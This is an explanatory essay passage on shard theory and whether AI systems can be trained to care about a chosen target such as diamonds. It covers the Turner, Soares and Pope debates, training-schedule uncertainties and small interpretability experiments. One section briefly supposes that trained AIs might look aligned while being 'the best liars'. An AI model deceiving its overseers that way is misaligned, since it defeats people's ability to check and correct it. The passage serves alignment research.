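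The harder disagreement is about what happens when the AI reflects on its goals. Soares observed that many human values depend on the situation. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but some could drop a bomb that killed as many. A person who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant strangers, or might decide that her horror at close range was irrational. People who reflect also don't always side with their strongest feeling. Someone may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and only faintly sense that it is wrong, yet side with that faint sense on reflection.

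Turner answered that an agent that mainly wants diamonds won't choose to become one that makes fewer of them. This is convincing if diamonds already dominate its decisions, including those about its own goals. One reader doubted that they would, because the part of the AI that reflects on its goals probably developed alongside habits such as investigating things and gaining power. Those habits might shape the resulting goals more than a habit of walking towards diamonds. The reader similarly has an urge to eat ice cream whenever he sees it, but he doesn't consider eating it a moral good and would expect to plan around the urge rather than make it one of his values.

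Some readers looked to human families for evidence. One asked whether people would stop having children as they became cleverer, given that they had evolved with so many substitute goals. Another replied that birth rates already tend to be lower among people with more education and income, and that any rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. The first reader pointed out that many people still want large families despite contraception and careers. The answer depends heavily on whose goal we are asking about. A couple who choose a dog over a baby may have kept all their own values, but an AI's designer would be in the position of evolution, not the couple.

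### Choices the recipe leaves open

*Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* (2023) argues that Turner's approach, even if its outline is sound, depends on settings that nobody knows how to choose. If the training environments are too simple, the AI can succeed with habits that don't involve the intended concept. If they become complex too quickly, it may fail to learn, or learn something else that works. There may be a good schedule, but designers would need some way to recognise it.

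Turner replied that the approach might work because values might form in much the same way under most reasonable schedules. This could be true even if nobody knows it yet, but his critic asked how we would ever find out, and added that a method has to be robust to the particular mistakes designers are likely to make. A good training schedule may well exist, just as a winning strategy exists in Hex, but a designer still has to decide what to do next.

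The order of events is another uncertain setting. Turner's plan needs early lessons about diamonds to shape everything the AI learns later. One reader suspected that early lessons matter less in larger networks, where each update makes a smaller change, although larger networks also receive more updates. The reader also questioned why training would build up the successful shard instead of strengthening everything that contributed to the reward.

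In December 2022 Turner narrowed his claim for the plan, adding a note that it doesn't aim at an AI that maximises diamonds, which he considers extremely hard and unnatural. Soares had objected that the original problem asked for such an AI, since learning to aim a mind at one simple target would teach researchers to aim minds in general. Turner thinks his critics chose the wrong problem. He also argues that a recipe can be useful without a theory, as "use deep learning" was for computer vision even though nobody could say what features the networks would learn.

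Pope's doubt is more basic. On the podcast AXRP in 2023, he said he doubted that any method exists for giving an AI whatever goal its designers choose. He said the best way to align an AI is to have it form values by the same process that forms them in people, and he compared this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the colours better, but a painted copy may also reproduce the texture and smell of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record. If human values have aspects we haven't noticed, copying the process gives us the best chance of including them.

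If Pope is right, the human case could help designers build an AI with roughly human values but not one that cares about diamonds above all. That would be useful for many purposes, but researchers would have to give up the claim that they can copy the human mechanism and use it to make an AI care about whatever they choose.

Nobody could safely test Turner's whole plan, since it succeeds only when the AI takes over the world, but researchers have tested parts of it. In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes it sometimes went for the cheese and other times for the corner. They found 11 parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could partly redirect the network by changing them. In 2024 Alex Cloud, Turner and colleagues controlled which parts of a network each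 training example could change, so they knew beforehand where a given behaviour would form. In a simple grid world, this helped them train an agent to head for a square labelled diamond rather than one labelled ghost, even when they could supervise only some of its attempts.

The second method addresses the difficulty Turner raised about trees, that designers can't know in advance where a concept will form. However, both studies used tiny worlds with a fixed ontology, so the cheese, for example, could never turn out to be made of something else.

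### From an example to a procedure

One of Soares's readers suggested a more experimental version of the plan. Researchers would train a million AIs with slightly different rewards, some for diamonds and others for bananas or chairs, and learn which rewards lead to which values. The reader saw the danger that the AIs that looked best might only be the best liars, so the researchers would also need a reliable way to see inside them. The proposal recognises that a lot of knowledge has to come between an example and a dependable method:

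| What researchers would have | What they could do with it | Where knowledge stands |
|---|---|---|
| An example | Reject the claim that caring about external things is impossible | People provide it |
| A description of what people come to care about, and how reliably | Estimate how often human development succeeds | Partial |
| A proposed mechanism | Design experiments that could prove it wrong | Byrnes's account is a detailed candidate, with its social circuits still unconfirmed |
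| A causal model that predicts which values form | Say in advance what a different upbringing or reward would produce | Fairly good for imprinting in chicks, poor for people |
| A causal model that also works for artificial systems | Predict an AI's motives from its training | Fragments, from small networks |
| A procedure that gives a chosen result in a new system | Build an AI that cares about diamonds, and know how often the attempt fails | Toy cases only, none of which involve an ontological shift |

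People can sometimes produce the attachment they want without a theory of how it forms. Shepherds have long raised guard-dog puppies among sheep, so that the dogs grow up attached to the flock and protect it from wolves. The shepherd decides beforehand what the dog will care about, and usually succeeds. This is closer to an intended binding than anything in human child-rearing.

The shepherd's method works partly because she can recover from failures. Some dogs play too roughly and kill lambs, or prefer people to sheep, and she notices and replaces them. She also understands sheep better than the dog does, and the dog will never revise its idea of a sheep in a way she can't follow. A designer who couldn't count on noticing a failure, or on getting another attempt, would need the causal models that the shepherd does without.
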